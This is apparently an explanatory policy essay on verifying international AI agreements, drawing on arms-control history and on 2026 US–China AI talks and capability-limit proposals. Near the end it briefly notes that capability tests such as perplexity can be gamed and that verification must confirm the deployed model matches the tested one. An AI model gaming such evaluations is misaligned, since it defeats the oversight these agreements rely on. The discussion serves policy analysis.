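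The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating it, but they learned the scale of the Soviet programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Tens of thousands of people had worked on it, so the estimate that 200 engineers would probably produce a whistleblower within a year is far too optimistic for a closed society.

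The same government largely kept to a 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Tests in the air produce fallout that other countries can detect, and the treaty let both sides continue testing underground. Negotiators had tried to ban underground tests too, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so they settled for banning tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

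In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably violated a later limit on the size of underground tests. Many seismologists concluded that American officials had overestimated the size of the explosions, because shock waves travelled more efficiently through the rock beneath the Soviet test site than beneath the American one. Imperfect verification can therefore lead one country to accuse another of breaking an agreement it has kept.

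The record on the spread of nuclear weapons is mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Most members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty have kept their promise not to build them. Alliances are part of the reason, since countries under American protection had less need for a bomb. Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated, and North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they mainly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Many countries later gave inspectors wider powers.

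Inspection can also help only while it lasts. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles, and inspectors watched them do it. The inspections ended in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a forbidden missile later that decade.

Hostile states sometimes keep treaties, but a treaty is a poor guide to their conduct if they can break it secretly and expect to gain. Advanced chips come from a few factories, much as the material for nuclear bombs comes from a few large plants. But AI also resembles biological weapons, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run an ordinary chatbot, just as one laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. A limit that only huge data centres could break would be fairly easy to verify. As training becomes cheaper and smaller sites become dangerous, the verification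 problem will become more like the one that defeated the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

### Agreement against biological terrorism

Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI but makes an exception for preventing biological attacks by individuals and small groups. He writes that "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." A contagious disease could kill their own citizens and threaten their hold on power.

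The Soviet programme doesn't contradict this, because a government can want a weapon for itself and still want to keep it from terrorists. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council, including Russia and China, voted unanimously to require every country to stop non-state groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. None of the great powers had a strong reason to oppose the requirement, though governments have carried it out unevenly.

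Countries would also have less to gain from breaking such an agreement. Letting terrorists get help with a plague gains a country almost nothing, whereas secretly training a better model may give it an advantage over its rivals. The main temptation is to save money. Amodei writes that the filters that block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He fears that competition will lead companies to weaken or remove the filters unless a common rule requires them.

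Governments could also agree to make all suppliers of genetic material screen their orders, since buyers can otherwise look for one that doesn't. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that screening should have stopped.

An agreement on open-weight models would be harder to reach, since Chinese companies benefit from publishing theirs. But inspectors would not need to search for violations, because publishing a model is a public act. Countries could require Adam Hadley's proposed safeguard tests before a release, and add tests of whether the model helps with biological weapons. A developer in any country outside the agreement could still publish a dangerous model, and one release would be enough to make it available to armed groups. The agreement would therefore need more members than one limiting frontier training, though each member would have to do much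 less.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and insisted that people keep control of it. He also wanted the countries to learn from each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, which would be hard to reconcile with American chip controls.

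The two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage defines an incident. The announcements are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

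ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit between the two countries produced no major breakthroughs, though they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise notes that the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. A channel for discussing incidents could still prevent a disaster. If an AI system broke into a Chinese power company, for example, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But China would have to believe them, and the channel does not limit what either country builds.

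Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" and had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026). China's summary, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), quotes Xi as calling for coordination to prevent AI's security risks and keep it "always under human control". *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reports that Trump warned during the same visit that regulation could hamper innovation.

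The next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, made a more specific claim. He told CNBC that the leaders had agreed people should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same answer he described a ban on autonomy only for "major military actions". That is much narrower, since it might allow a drone to choose its own target in a small raid.

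Neither version appeared in the written statements after the talks, Voice of America reported. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge that people would control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put it in writing. Both pledges are nearly impossible to verify from outside, because an autonomous drone can look exactly like one that needs human approval.

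The talks have not slowed competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent argued that a technological lead was America's best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government can sincerely want both a lead and a promise about weapons, but Chinese officials may find it hard to believe in American restraint while the US tightens chip restrictions.

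### Limits on what models can do

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal resembles the first step in Krueger's sequence, where company leaders agree before governments do.

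OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that always gives the correct token a 25 percent chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. Measuring perplexity takes little computation and gives a precise result. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on perplexity would not become outdated when somebody found a more efficient way to train.

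Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. That can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text.

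Any limit on what models can do would need a test that laboratories could not cheat, and an outsider would have to confirm that the tested model was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware could eventually confirm this without exposing a model's weights, but they consider the science of testing models still immature. The amount of computation is easier to check but is a weaker indicator of danger. An agreement could use both measures. Inspectors could use a limit on computation to decide which models they must examine, then use tests of specific abilities, such as help with biological weapons, to decide what happens next.

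Altman and Brockman's proposal would also have to cover companies outside the United States, or Moonshot and DeepSeek could overtake the laboratories that kept to a limit. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they could ask the officials in their new dialogue to work out a test that both countries would accept.
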